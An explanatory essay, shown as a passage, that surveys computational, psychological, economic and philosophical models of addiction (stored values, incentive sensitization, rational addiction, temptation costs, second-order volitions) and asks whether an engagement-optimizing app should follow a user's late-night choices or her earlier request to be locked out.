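# Addiction and the question of whose preferences an engagement-optimizing AI should serve

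## The problem of the divided user, and how planning, habit and craving can pull apart

In addiction, a person keeps taking a drug, or keeps up an activity such as gambling, despite serious harm and often despite saying they want to stop. The term has no settled definition. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) traces how early definitions described a lack of will, later ones a disease, and current ones a problem in the brain's decision-making systems. Under any of these definitions, an addicted person's words and actions often give conflicting evidence of what they want.

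That split matters for artificial intelligence because many AI systems learn about people chiefly from what they do. Engagement optimization means training or tuning a system to increase measured use, such as clicks, watch time, session length or return visits. It is common in recommender systems, which select and rank what a user sees next, and a company can also apply it to a chatbot. It usually rests on the assumption that what people choose shows what they prefer, which economists call revealed preference. On that assumption, an hour of watching is evidence that the viewer wanted that hour more than anything else on offer, and a system that gets people to watch for more hours gives them more of what they want.

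Suppose a person asks an app at noon to keep her off it after 11 p.m. because she has been sleeping badly and blames the scrolling. At 11:30 that night she opens the app anyway, taps past the reminder, and stays for forty minutes. No emergency has come up, and she has learned nothing new since noon.

An engagement-optimizing system records the 11:30 opening, the items she paused on, the forty minutes she spent, and whether she comes back the next day. Its objective counts all of this as success. The system also records her noon request, but only as another visit. A settings file may store what she asked for, but this doesn't affect the objective unless the designers have included it. If a lock had kept her out, the data would show only forty fewer minutes of use. The log also leaves out how the session felt and what she thought of it in the morning.

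Her request at noon expresses a reflective wish, which is what a person says they want after thinking about it. The session at 11:30 is an addictive choice, which is a choice to use again despite a reflective wish not to. This definition applies whether or not she could have resisted.

The app could serve her choice to open it by showing her the best feed available, or it could serve her wish that it stay shut. A designer might instead care whether the forty minutes gave her pleasure or made her life go better, whatever she said or did. A designer who doubts that she has a single true preference might look for a fair rule, such as a ten-minute delay that she could tolerate both at noon and at 11:30.

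Deciding among these takes ethics and some idea of how a person can give one answer at noon and the other at night without having lied or changed her mind. Psychologists and computer scientists have several models of how this happens, which place the split in different parts of the person's decision-making.

### Planning, stored values and the pull of a cue

The models are based on the claim that a brain has more than one method of choosing, and that these methods can lead to different choices. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) presents an influential version that uses two methods from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning from reward.

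Under model-based control, an animal predicts the outcomes of its actions and values those outcomes at the time it chooses. Daw and colleagues describe this as searching a tree of possibilities. A rat in a training box predicts that pressing a lever will put a pellet in the tray, which it can then eat, and it values the pellet according to how hungry it is today. Under model-free control, the rat acts on a single stored number for pressing the lever, which is a running summary of how rewarding pressing has been and doesn't record that the reward is a pellet.

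Searching the tree is slow, takes memory and adds errors at every step, while a stored number is available instantly but goes out of date. O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli (2017), in *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, note that planning can help a predator stalking its prey but would be disastrous for the prey, which has to flee immediately. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses whichever method gives the more certain estimate. Early in training, the tree is more certain because a single experience immediately informs the value of every step leading up to it. After long practice, the stored number is often more certain because it has had time to settle, while every new search introduces noise.

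At noon, the user plans by thinking through how a late session on the app would lead to a short night and a bad morning, which she doesn't want. At 11:30 p.m., she is in bed with her phone within reach, a situation in which she has opened the app hundreds of times. Opening it has a high stored value in that situation, and she can act on that value without thinking through the consequences.

Under Pavlovian control, unlike planning or control by stored action values, a cue triggers approach or avoidance whether or not the response gets the animal anything. If a key lights up shortly before food arrives, pigeons start to peck the key, although the food comes regardless. *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) discusses a version in which a peck cancels the food. The birds still peck, though less often, and lose food as a result. In another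 experiment, chicks could not learn to run away from food in order to reach it.

Dayan and colleagues model the pigeon with a weight ω, between 0 and 1, on the Pavlovian pull toward the key, and a weight of 1 − ω on the learned values of pecking and holding back. The reward is 1 for holding back and 0 for pecking, and the bird learns both values correctly. It ends up holding back almost every time when ω is 0.2, but on only about four trials in ten when ω is 0.8. So the bird can correctly estimate the reward for each action and still take the less rewarding one.

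People show something similar. In *Pavlovian impatience*, Burghoorn, Scheres and colleagues (2024) analyzed the play of 184 people in a game where they had to learn which gems to collect with a key press and which to leave alone. The prize for a correct response was either €28 in 120 days or a smaller sum the same day, adjusted for each player until the two were about equally attractive. Players were still more inclined to press the key when the money was immediate. The immediate reward therefore had a pull beyond the value they placed on it, and a lit screen on the nightstand could plausibly have the same effect. Dayan and colleagues suspect that this kind of pull causes much of what looks like conflict between short-term and long-term goals, as when a dieter sees a cream bun.

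### What happens to a stored value when the outcome turns bad

Psychologists use an experiment called devaluation to distinguish planning from reliance on stored values. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for a food pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets unappealing, either by feeding the rats pellets until they are full or by pairing the pellets with illness. Finally, they return the rats to the lever but deliver no food, so the rats can't learn anything new about the pellets during the test. In Redish's explanation, which uses cheese as the food, a rat that plans will stop pressing because it expects cheese and now finds cheese disgusting. A rat that relies on a stored value will keep pressing because it doesn't consider the cheese when it chooses.

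A simple rule for updating a stored value shows how far the two can drift apart. Dayan and colleagues use the same rule for their pigeon:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the stored value of an action, r is the reward that has just followed it, and α sets how much each new experience counts. With α = 0.1, each update moves Q a tenth of the way from its old value to the latest reward. If Q starts at zero and every reward is 1, it rises to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and reaches about 0.995 after the fiftieth reward.

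If the outcome's value then changes to −1, a planner who knows this will value the action at −1 the next time she evaluates it, without having to try it again. The stored value stays at 0.995 until she acts again and experiences the result. The first bad experience lowers it to 0.795, and it becomes negative only after the seventh, when it reaches −0.046. With slower learning (α = 0.05) and the same history, it takes thirteen bad experiences to become negative.

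The value that the app user's habit system has stored for late scrolling is probably too high. Some of her late sessions are good, and averaging them with the bad ones may keep the stored value from ever falling below zero. The harm also comes late. Redish remarks that drugs provide fast rewards and slow consequences, and the same is true of a feed that amuses her at 11:35 and leaves her worse off at seven the next morning. She can completely change her mind about late scrolling over lunch, and the stored value can still be the same when she goes to bed.

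Real rats behave both ways. In the experiments that Daw and colleagues review, moderately trained rats press the lever less once the food has lost its value, while heavily trained rats keep pressing. But rats that have learned two different actions for two different foods stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. The last step before eating, the visit to the food tray, also seems to stay sensitive, though the evidence for this is weaker. If the same is true of phones, reaching for the device would become habitual sooner than what she does once the feed is open.

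An action that survives devaluation may be a habit running on a stored value, but Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, offer another explanation. After long training, an animal may still predict an outcome, but only as something juicy and pleasant rather than as watermelon. If illness then puts the animal off watermelon, this general prediction may not change. A user who opens the app at 11:30 because they vaguely expect something good would be planning in a sense, though badly. This is one reason researchers still dispute the common view that model-free control is the same as habit.

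The way an experimenter measures a preference can also affect which decision method the animal uses. Redish describes two ways of measuring how much a rat values cocaine. In one, each dose requires more lever presses than the last, from one to two, four, eight and eventually a thousand, and the experimenter notes when the rat gives up. Rats will press more for cocaine than for saccharin. But when the same rats can choose between two levers, one for each, they reliably choose saccharin, although in some experiments a subset chooses cocaine. Redish thinks the rising number of presses probably engages the stored values and the side-by-side choice engages planning. If so, revealed preference has a problem regardless of what the chooser says, because behavior alone yields two opposite rankings.

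### A reward that never becomes fully expected

Stored values normally stop changing once they match what happens, because this kind of learning depends on surprise. Redish gives the example of a soda machine. A customer who gets two cans for the price of one becomes more willing to use the machine again, and one who gets no can becomes less willing. A customer who gets the one can they expected still enjoys it but learns nothing. Researchers call the difference between what happened and what the learner expected the prediction error, written δ. Neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, behave much as if they carried this signal. They fire at an unexpected reward, and once a cue predicts the reward, they fire at the cue instead.

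Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, worked out what follows if a drug raises dopamine directly, by chemistry, however well the learner predicted its arrival. When the learner moves from one state to the next, the error becomes

δ = max{γ^d [R + V(next)] − V(now) + D, D}

R is the reward on arrival, V is the stored value of a state, γ^d is a discount for the delay d, and D is the drug's own contribution. As before, the stored value then moves by a fraction of the error.

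A simplified case shows the effect. It ignores the delay and any later states, keeps Redish's settings of R = 1.0 and D = 0.025, and moves the stored value by a tenth of δ with each use. The value of an ordinary reward would level off at 1, but here it passes 1 on the thirty-sixth use. Because δ can never fall below D, every further use adds 0.0025, and after 400 more uses the stored value is about 2 for a reward that is still worth 1. This continued growth depends on the "max" in the formula. If Redish had only added D to the usual error, the value would have settled at 1.025, and the model would describe a slightly overvalued reward.

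In the full model, simulated agents used less of the drug as its cost rose, but the drop was smaller than for natural rewards (slopes of −0.8 and −1.5, respectively). The more often they had used the drug, the larger the alternative reward needed to draw them away from it. Redish considers it "highly unlikely" that values in a living brain rise without limit, and shows that they stay finite if each dose slightly weakens the effect of dopamine. Later tests on rats have partly supported the model and partly contradicted it.

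An app puts no chemical into anyone's brain, so the argument for a D above zero does not carry over to the feed at 11:30. *Disordered gambling*, an article on the idea of behavioral addiction, points out that the argument implies drugs have a unique power to addict that ordinary behaviors lack. In his later chapter, Redish treats the added signal as only one of several ways decision-making can fail. In a gambling model he built with colleagues, which involves no drug, wins raise the value of a situation, but losses lead the simulated gambler to reclassify it as a different situation instead of lowering the original's value.

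### "Wanting" and "liking"

Redish distinguishes δ from pleasure. Two psychologists at the University of Michigan, Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, had already based a theory of addiction on the distinction between pleasure and motivation. They call the pleasure of consuming a reward "liking". They use "wanting" for incentive salience, the pull of a reward or its cue, and put the word in quotation marks because this pull can occur without pleasure and without anything the person would recognize as a considered desire.

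The first evidence came from rats' facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do, which gives experimenters a measure of "liking" that does not depend on how hard the animal works for food. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, report that after they destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain, rats never again ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, but still licked their lips when sugar solution reached their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food, with no sign that they enjoyed it more.

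Robinson and Berridge (1993), in *The neural basis of drug craving*, combined this with the finding that repeated doses of many drugs make the dopamine system more reactive, sometimes for months or years. If dopamine drives "wanting" and not "liking", repeated use should increase "wanting" while "liking" stays level or falls as tolerance sets in. They named this incentive sensitization. The increased "wanting" comes in bursts, when the person encounters a drug cue or vividly imagines the drug, and stress or excitement can strengthen it.

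Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, put the idea into a formula. In its main version, the pull of a cue is

"wanting" = κ × r + γ × V(next)

where r is the learned value of the reward tied to the cue, γ × V(next) is the discounted value of whatever comes after, and κ stands for the present state of the body and brain. At κ = 1 the formula gives ordinary learned value. Satiety pushes κ below 1, and hunger, intoxication or sensitization pushes it above. Pleasure on consumption appears nowhere in the formula and can go its own way. Some invented numbers, with the later term set to zero, show what that allows:

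| Stage | Learned value r | κ | "Wanting" | "Liking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First uses | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| After sensitization and tolerance | 1.0 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Learned value has caught up with the duller pleasure | 0.6 | 5 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

"Wanting" triples while "liking" falls by two fifths. The person may well notice the decline and learn to expect less, but a larger κ can still outweigh that correction, as the bottom row shows. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the pull can grow even when the person correctly predicts that the reward will not be worth it.

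Timing also matters in the formula, because κ multiplies only the immediate reward. Suppose an early cue leads to a late cue, which leads immediately to a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. Raising κ from 1 to 3 leaves the early cue's value at 0.9 but raises the late cue's from 1 to 3. Zhang and colleagues tested this sequence in rats, using two signals followed by sugar, and found that amphetamine and earlier sensitization chiefly amplified the response of brain cells to the second signal. Thinking about the app at noon is like the early cue and holding the phone at 11:30 p.m. is like the late one, so a person could describe her desires accurately at lunch and still badly underestimate what she will feel at bedtime.

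This kind of pull can even reverse without new learning. Dayan and Berridge describe an experiment in which a lever sliding into the cage announced a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. Rats learned to shrink from the lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. The experimenters then gave them injections that produced a craving for salt, a state the rats had never been in. The next time they saw the lever, they approached, sniffed and nibbled it, before tasting the salt water again. A value stored from past experience would still have been negative. Zhang and colleagues handle such reversals with a second version of the formula, which adds the logarithm of κ instead of multiplying by κ, so that a strong enough state can make a negative value positive.

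People can also be unaware of their own "wanting." Robinson and Berridge describe a study in which cocaine users could press one button for a dose of the drug too low to feel and another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless, and many insisted that they had tried the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Someone relying only on their reports would have missed this preference, if it counts as one.

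Robinson and Berridge apply the theory only to vulnerable individuals. They think that many people who use drugs, even heavily, never become sensitized and can stop if they choose. A strong urge also does not necessarily make someone helpless. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, point out that people cannot directly control their dopamine system any more than their eyesight, but may still have some control over how it affects what they do.

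### Planned, "liked", endorsed

The models contain at least three separate contrasts, and a person can fall on either side of each. Popular accounts of addiction tend to merge these into a single conflict between a thoughtful self that plans and knows best and a self driven by habit and craving.

Whether an action is planned or habitual depends on how the person selected it. Planning can serve an addiction, as in Redish's example of an addict who robs a convenience store for drug money, which nobody does as a well-practiced routine. Nor does a habit necessarily work against a person's aims. Daw and colleagues describe planning and the stored values behind habits as ways of pursuing the same rewards that differ only in the information they use. On this account, a person who keeps seeking an outcome after it has been spoiled is acting on outdated information, not on a second set of aims.

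"Liking" a reward means taking pleasure in it, and "wanting" it means being drawn to it. This distinction does not match the one between planning and habit either. In the salt experiment, the rats approached the lever even though their only habit was to avoid it. For most rewards, most of the time, "wanting" and "liking" occur together, so the user who opens the app at 11:30 may be enjoying it.

A person endorses a motive when she approves of being moved by it. Philosophers often describe this in terms of second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. Endorsement does not depend on pleasure or planning. She might charge her phone beside the bed on purpose, look forward all evening to using it, enjoy every minute, and still wish she were someone who slept instead. She might also see her sister's name on the screen, feel a sudden urge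 to call, do so without thinking, get little pleasure from the conversation, and be glad in the morning that she is the kind of person who calls.

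## The view that choices show what the person wants

On the simplest view, the app user wants to be on the app. At 11:30 she could have had the feed or sleep, and she chose the feed. Her request at noon was, on this view, only a forecast or a hope, and her choice when she had both options is better evidence of what she prefers. This can sound glib when applied to addiction, but economists have built versions that account for tolerance, sudden quitting and even the wish for a lock on the phone.

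### The rational addict

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) argued that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that an addicted person has stable preferences, looks ahead, and follows one consistent plan over time. Their examples include work, religion and television as well as drugs.

Economists use "utility" for a number that ranks how well different situations satisfy a person's preferences. In Becker and Murphy's model, her utility at any moment depends partly on how much she uses now and partly on a stock, S, that sums up her past use:

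change in S = c − dS

Here c is current use and d is the rate at which the stock fades. With one unit of use a year and d = 0.1, the stock climbs and levels off near ten units.

In a harmful addiction, a larger stock of past use lowers her utility at any given level of use, so the same dose satisfies her less than it once did, which is known as tolerance. A larger stock also raises the value of using a little more, which pushes a heavy user toward further use. Becker and Murphy call it reinforcement when past use raises present use.

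That push alone does not make someone addicted, because a person who looks ahead also sees the harm growing. For her, the full price of a dose is what she pays today plus the damage it will do later. Past use raises present use only if the extra value of using outweighs the rise in full price, which happens when

(ρ + 2d) × K > H

K is how much each unit of stock adds to the value of further use, H is how much it adds to the harm that the next unit of stock would do, and ρ is the rate at which she discounts the future. Suppose K is 1 and H is 0.5. For a patient person with ρ = 0.05, and with d = 0.1, the left side is 0.25, and a history of heavy use leads her to cut back. For an impatient person with ρ = 0.4 and the same d, the left side is 0.6, and she is at risk of addiction. The patient person is also at risk if the stock fades faster, at d = 0.3, because the harm no longer lasts long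 enough to deter her.

If the effect is strong enough, the stock has a tipping point, above which use climbs and below which it falls to nothing. A person just above the tipping point expects to use heavily in the future, which makes heavy use worthwhile now, while a person just below it expects to be free of the drug soon, which makes heavy use pointless. Becker and Murphy conclude that strong addictions should end abruptly, by going "cold turkey", and that weakness of will isn't needed to explain this. A period of stress can also push someone past the tipping point and leave her addicted after the stress ends.

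Critics objected that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be even unhappier without the drug. They compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, both groups mean that they will act once they find a way to do so whose long-term benefits sufficiently outweigh its short-term drawbacks. The noon request would then be sincere, but it would express a wish for an easier way to stop.

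### Smoking less before the price goes up

The theory makes a prediction that could have turned out false. Suppose a state announces in March that its cigarette tax will rise in June. A smoker driven only by past use has no reason to change before June. A rational addict expects to smoke less from June onward, which makes smoking now less worthwhile, so she starts cutting down in April.

Becker and two colleagues found support for this in yearly data on cigarette sales, but Gruber and Kőszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, showed that the result was fragile. State legislatures had enacted only 8 of 160 tax changes at least a year before they took effect, so smokers could hardly have anticipated the rest that far ahead. The result also changed sign when Gruber and Kőszegi allowed for a separate trend in each state.

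They ran a better test using the months between when a tax was enacted and when it took effect. Their data on smoking came from American birth records for 1989 to 1996, which cover roughly four million mothers a year. Mothers smoked less once a tax increase became law, even though they were not yet paying it. An announced price increase of 10 percent was associated with a drop of about 2 percent in cigarettes smoked. Cigarette sales rose in the same months because people stocked up. In California, sales jumped from 6.68 packs per person in November 1988 to 8.71 in December, just before a large tax increase.

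New mothers are not typical smokers, and some may have hidden their smoking. But the drop remained when Gruber and Kőszegi accounted for state trends, and stored values alone can't easily explain it, because an announcement is not a reward or punishment that a smoker has already experienced. At least some users of a highly addictive drug take the future into account.

### Paying to have fewer options

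Gruber and Kőszegi point out that a rational addict, who plans consistently, might use an aid that makes quitting less unpleasant but has no reason to make smoking more unpleasant. Yet people do this. In one study Gruber and Kőszegi cite, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette over their daily limit. This might seem to suggest that such a person has two selves, one trying to restrain the other.

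Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, showed that the conclusion doesn't follow. Their example is a woman who prefers a vegetarian lunch but knows that she will crave a hamburger at noon, so she picks a restaurant that doesn't serve them. In standard theory an extra option can never hurt, because she can ignore it. Gul and Pesendorfer assume instead that resisting a tempting option has a cost. The value of a set of options is

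max(u + v) − max(v)

where u ranks the options as she would if she could commit in advance, and v measures how tempting each one is. She takes the option with the highest u + v. The gap in v between the most tempting option and the one she takes is the cost of self-control.

For the app user, let sleep have a u of 10 and a v of 0, and let the feed have a u of 4. If the feed's v is 3, she goes to sleep, because u + v is 10 for sleep and 7 for the feed, but resisting lowers the evening's value by 3, to 7. If the feed's v is 8, she opens the app, because u + v is now 12 for the feed, and the evening's value is 12 − 8 = 4. With a lock, the evening's value is 10 in both cases. She would therefore give up something for the lock even on nights when she would have resisted without it, though u and v stay the same from noon to bedtime.

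In *Harmful Addiction* (2005), Gul and Pesendorfer let past use increase the weight on temptation. They call a choice compulsive if it differs from what the person would have committed to, and a drug addictive if using more of it makes later choices more compulsive. They still equate welfare with choice. If a user chooses at noon to lock herself out of an app, that shows she is better off locked out. If she opens the app at 11:30 with no lock in place, that shows only that giving in was better for her than struggling to resist.

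Gul and Pesendorfer give the example of a smoker who has thrown away his last pack and then accepts a cigarette from a friend. They hold that the friend has plainly harmed the smoker, even though the friend could say that yesterday's self wanted to quit and today's self did not. By the same reasoning, an app that lets a user set a lock and then tempts her to bypass it at 11:25 makes her worse off, even by a standard based entirely on choices. A system that learns only from her opening the app at 11:30 leaves out her choice to set the lock.

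Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge a limit to this defense in a footnote. Some people wrongly predict their own behavior and turn down a lock because they think they won't need it. For such people, equating welfare with choice "would not make sense".

### What the drug is for

These models treat the attraction of the drug as given. Hanna Pickard, a philosopher who has also worked in a clinic for people with personality disorders, asks what people get out of using drugs. In *Responsibility without Blame for Addiction* (Pickard, 2017), she describes how the clinic's staff regarded addiction as a form of self-harm, which relieves distress in the short term but makes things worse in the long term. *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, a review of the evidence on coping, lists many studies in which using drugs to cope helps account for the link between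 trauma or psychiatric symptoms and more severe dependence. Most of these studies measured each person only once, so they cannot establish what causes what.

Drug use can also give someone an identity. In *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, Pickard (2026) describes an informal study in which the psychologist Robert West asked smokers in their first week of quitting whether they were smokers or ex-smokers. Six months later, half of the self-described ex-smokers were still abstinent, and all of the self-described smokers had gone back to smoking. The self-described ex-smokers may simply have been more likely to quit anyway. But Pickard suggests that if calling oneself an ex-smoker helps a person quit, valuing an identity as an addict may help keep a person using drugs, because addicts are supposed to use drugs.

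As evidence that people retain some control, Pickard notes that drug users in laboratories often choose money over a dose, and that small prizes for clean urine samples help people abstain. Some users even put themselves through withdrawal to lower their tolerance, so that their next period of use costs less. *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards underpins vulnerability to and recovery from addiction* reviews laboratory tests in which people choose a drug less often after it has lost value, and treats the results as further evidence of some control.

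The psychologist Gene Heyman bases his case on how many people stop. In *Addiction and Choice* (Heyman, 2013), he uses a survey of more than 42,000 Americans. Half of those who had ever been dependent on cocaine had stopped using it at clinically significant levels within four years. For marijuana it took six years, and for alcohol sixteen. The share who quit each year was about 16 percent for cocaine and 4 percent for alcohol, and hardly depended on how long people had been addicted. Most never had professional help, and they often gave reasons for quitting such as wanting to be a better parent. Surveys can miss people who have died or whose lives are in disorder, though Heyman doubts that there are enough of them to change the results. He also reports that more than 15 percent of alcoholics were still drinking heavily well into their sixties.

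Neither Pickard nor Heyman concludes that addictive choices serve the chooser's good. For Pickard, the central puzzle of addiction is why people keep using drugs when doing so is so clearly against their own good. Heyman writes that addiction is not compulsive drug use, "but it also is not rational drug use". He explains addiction by the difference between what is best right now and what is best overall.

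Suppose a night on the feed is worth 10 and a night with a book is worth 8, but both lose half a point for each of the last ten nights the user spent on the feed. The feed is always better by 2, so someone who compares only tonight's options will always choose it and end up with 5 a night, while someone who always reads gets 8. Every choice of the feed was free and correctly picked the better option for that night, but together they left the user worse off, which Becker and Murphy's planner would have foreseen.

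The success of small incentives also casts doubt on the idea that an addicted person has already weighed everything. If the prospect of losing his job and marriage has not stopped someone, a modest prize would be unlikely to do so unless he was almost indifferent between using and quitting. He may instead give more weight to a prize this week than to the loss of his marriage next year. Henden, Melberg and Røgeberg (2013), in *Addiction*, accept that there is ample evidence of voluntary drug use but argue that both the choice view and the compulsion view are mistaken.

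### Cheap talk and the case against overriding people

The case for trusting choices can be made even if people plan imperfectly, because what they say they want may be weaker evidence. People can say they want to quit without giving anything up, and they often win approval for saying it. A choice means giving something up, as the user did at 11:30 by losing forty minutes of sleep to the feed.

What people say they will do can also be a poor predictor of what they do. Gruber and Kőszegi cite a survey of American high school seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, in which the students' answers did not help predict who would quit. Of those who said they would still be smoking in five years, 72 percent were, compared with 74 percent of those who said they would not be.

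An AI therefore needs a strong justification to override a person's choice on the basis of something she said earlier. It would have to establish that she meant the earlier statement seriously, that she hasn't changed her mind since, and that she has no good reason for an exception, such as waiting for news of a sick parent. If it gets this wrong, she suffers the consequences. Its designers would also decide which of her remarks count as her real wishes, and they may be tempted to pick the ones they agree with. Gul and Pesendorfer would allow a policy that gives people the commitment they have chosen, but leave "no room for paternalistic intervention" beyond that.

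This argument is a strong objection to locking someone out because she once complained about her screen time. It is much weaker when she has set the lock herself, and weaker still if she gave something up to get it, as people in some field studies have done. It also doesn't justify a company encouraging the choice, since not sending a notification at 11:25 doesn't override anything she has chosen.

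### From choices to watch time

A platform that treats watch time as value applies the same inference to every session and trains its recommender system to increase total watch time.

Even if every viewer were one of Becker and Murphy's rational addicts, their theory would support leaving her free to watch, but not using her hours as a measure of her welfare. A choice to keep watching shows at most that the next minute was worth having, and gives little indication of how much it was worth. Someone who finds the right repair video in two minutes may gain more than someone who searches for twenty. In a harmful addiction, a larger stock of past use also raises consumption while lowering utility, so viewing time can rise as the viewer's life gets worse. Becker and Murphy say that divorce and unemployment can likewise make people unhappier while increasing their use.

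### The same evidence with a different verdict

Gruber and Kőszegi found evidence that smokers look ahead, but they did not conclude that this confirmed rational addiction. Becker and Murphy's model assumes foresight, but it also assumes that people are consistent over time, so that a person will still want next week what she now plans for it.

Gruber and Kőszegi kept the first assumption and dropped the second. In their version, a person multiplies the value of everything after the present moment by an extra factor β, which is less than 1. Suppose the late session gives 5 units of pleasure tonight and takes away 8 tomorrow, and β is 0.5. At noon, both effects are in the future, so she values the session at 0.5 × (5 − 8) = −1.5 and plans to skip it. At 11:30, the pleasure is immediate, so she values the session at 5 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 and opens the app.

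She still gives the future some weight, so she also smokes less when she hears of a coming tax. Gruber and Kőszegi could not tell the two models apart with their data. Gul and Pesendorfer derive the same response from temptation: a higher price later means more resisting later, which makes it more costly to strengthen the temptation now. The three models agree on what smokers will do and disagree on what would help them:

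| Model | Less smoking after an announced price rise? | Does she want a lock? | Can a tax make her better off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and Murphy | Yes | No | No, except by reducing harm from others' smoking |
| Gul and Pesendorfer | Yes | Yes, to avoid temptation | No in their main model, because the temptation stays within reach |
| Gruber and Kőszegi | Yes | Yes, if she foresees her later choice | Yes |

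The disagreement makes a large difference to how heavily cigarettes should be taxed. Gruber and Kőszegi estimate that a pack costs a smoker about $30 in lost life, roughly a hundred times their estimate of the harm to other people. On Becker and Murphy's theory, the smoker has already taken that $30 into account, so only the harm to others can justify a tax. If smokers' preferences are mildly inconsistent over time (β = 0.9 from one month to the next), Gruber and Kőszegi calculate that the best tax is at least about a dollar a pack higher.

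To reach that figure, they judge the smoker's welfare by her patient preferences, which means siding with noon over 11:30. They also concede that they have not proved that smokers are inconsistent. Gul and Pesendorfer cite a Connecticut poll in which 66 percent of smokers opposed a higher cigarette tax, which would be surprising if smokers saw the tax as help with self-control. But a smoker who wrongly expects to quit soon would see no need for that help. The survey of high school seniors suggests that such mistakes are common, and O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) argue in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* that self-control problems plausibly lead to severe addiction only in people who are partly unaware of them. The seniors predicted their own smoking poorly, so many who smoked for another five years had not knowingly accepted doing so, and their smoking was also poor evidence of what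 they wanted.

The price studies rule out the idea that smokers never look ahead, and the research on quitting makes it hard to see addicted people as helpless. Choices are therefore evidence of what people want. The 11:30 opening shows that, at that hour and with the phone in reach, she chose the feed over sleep. Whether she was better off for it depends on how fully she had considered the effects on the next day, and on whether she was enjoying the feed or tired of resisting it. Neither this opening nor a record of many more can settle these questions, because different combinations of preferences and errors can produce the same choices. A designer who counts each opening as a benefit to her is relying on Becker and Murphy's theory, or a stronger one, as well as the data.

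## The view that the reflective wish is what the person wants

The app user's request at noon was about whether she wanted to act on her desire for the feed or her desire for sleep at 11:30. Some philosophers think this request has more authority than her choice at 11:30 because it expresses her attitude to her own desires. If they are right, an AI that serves her should do what she asked at noon and treat the late session as something that went wrong.

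Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of such attitudes in his 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, which Watson (1982) reprinted in the essay collection *Free Will*.

### Three addicts

Frankfurt defines a person's will as the desire that actually moves her to act. Some second-order desires are not about the will. He imagines a doctor who wants to crave a drug to understand his addicted patients, but does not want to take it. The second-order desires that matter to Frankfurt are those in which a person wants a particular desire to be her will. He calls these second-order volitions. The noon request expresses one, because the user wants her desire for sleep to move her at bedtime.

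Frankfurt then describes three addicts with the same bodily condition and the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction, tries everything he can think of to overcome it, and always fails. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he sides with the desire to abstain, so he can say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to restore the craving if it faded. The wanton addict may also feel torn, but he does not care which desire wins. Frankfurt counts all animals and very young children, and perhaps some adults, as wantons.

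An AI that followed this view would help the unwilling addict abstain and would never count his drug use as a success. It would leave the willing addict alone, or even help him, because he approves of his craving. Stopping him for the sake of his health would require a different argument. The view gives no guidance about the wanton, who has no second-order volition for the AI to follow, or about someone whose second-order desires conflict. If the app user wants to be a person who sleeps and also one whose friends can always reach her at night, she may have no settled view about which desire she wants to act on.

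All three addicts keep taking the drug, so an AI could not tell from a record of their use which one it was dealing with. A reader commenting on Cosmos Institute's *What You Want To Want*, an essay that applies Frankfurt's ideas to phones, similarly argues that recommender systems that learn only from behavior miss any second-order desire that behavior does not show. The unwilling addict's struggle might show in his behavior, for example if he keeps deleting and reinstalling an app, but an engagement-optimizing system would count each reinstallation as a returning user.

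The essay argues that most people who want to use their phones less are not addicts. It cites a survey of more than 3,000 students in which 74 percent had tried to cut down, but distinguishes wanting to cut down from being unable to. Many people can change their behavior by deleting an app or changing a setting. But the case for following the noon request does not depend on the user being helpless at 11:30. Even if she could have resisted, she went against her own request, and a small obstacle might have been enough to help her keep to it.

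### Discounting some choices and keeping others

In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel treat some of an addict's choices as mistakes and others as evidence of what he wants. Their model assumes that addicts often use by mistake, that past use makes them sensitive to cues that trigger these mistakes, and that they understand this about themselves and try to manage it.

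In the model, a person is in one of two modes. In the "cold" mode she chooses what she most prefers, which may include the drug. In the "hot" mode she takes the drug regardless of what she prefers. She is more likely to enter the hot mode if she has used the drug a lot in the past, if her way of life exposes her to many reminders of it, such as at parties, or if she happens to encounter a strong cue.

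Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, trace the mistakes to the dopamine system, which they describe as a fast, simple mechanism for forecasting pleasure. As in Redish's model, drugs act on it directly, so it learns to forecast far more pleasure than they give. Slower reasoning can override the forecast, but a strong forecast captures attention, which makes overriding it harder. They cite an addict who rushed out to find heroin while knowing it was disastrous for him. They report that 70 percent of American smokers in 2000 said they wanted to quit completely and 41 percent stopped for at least a day, but only 4.7 percent managed more than three months.

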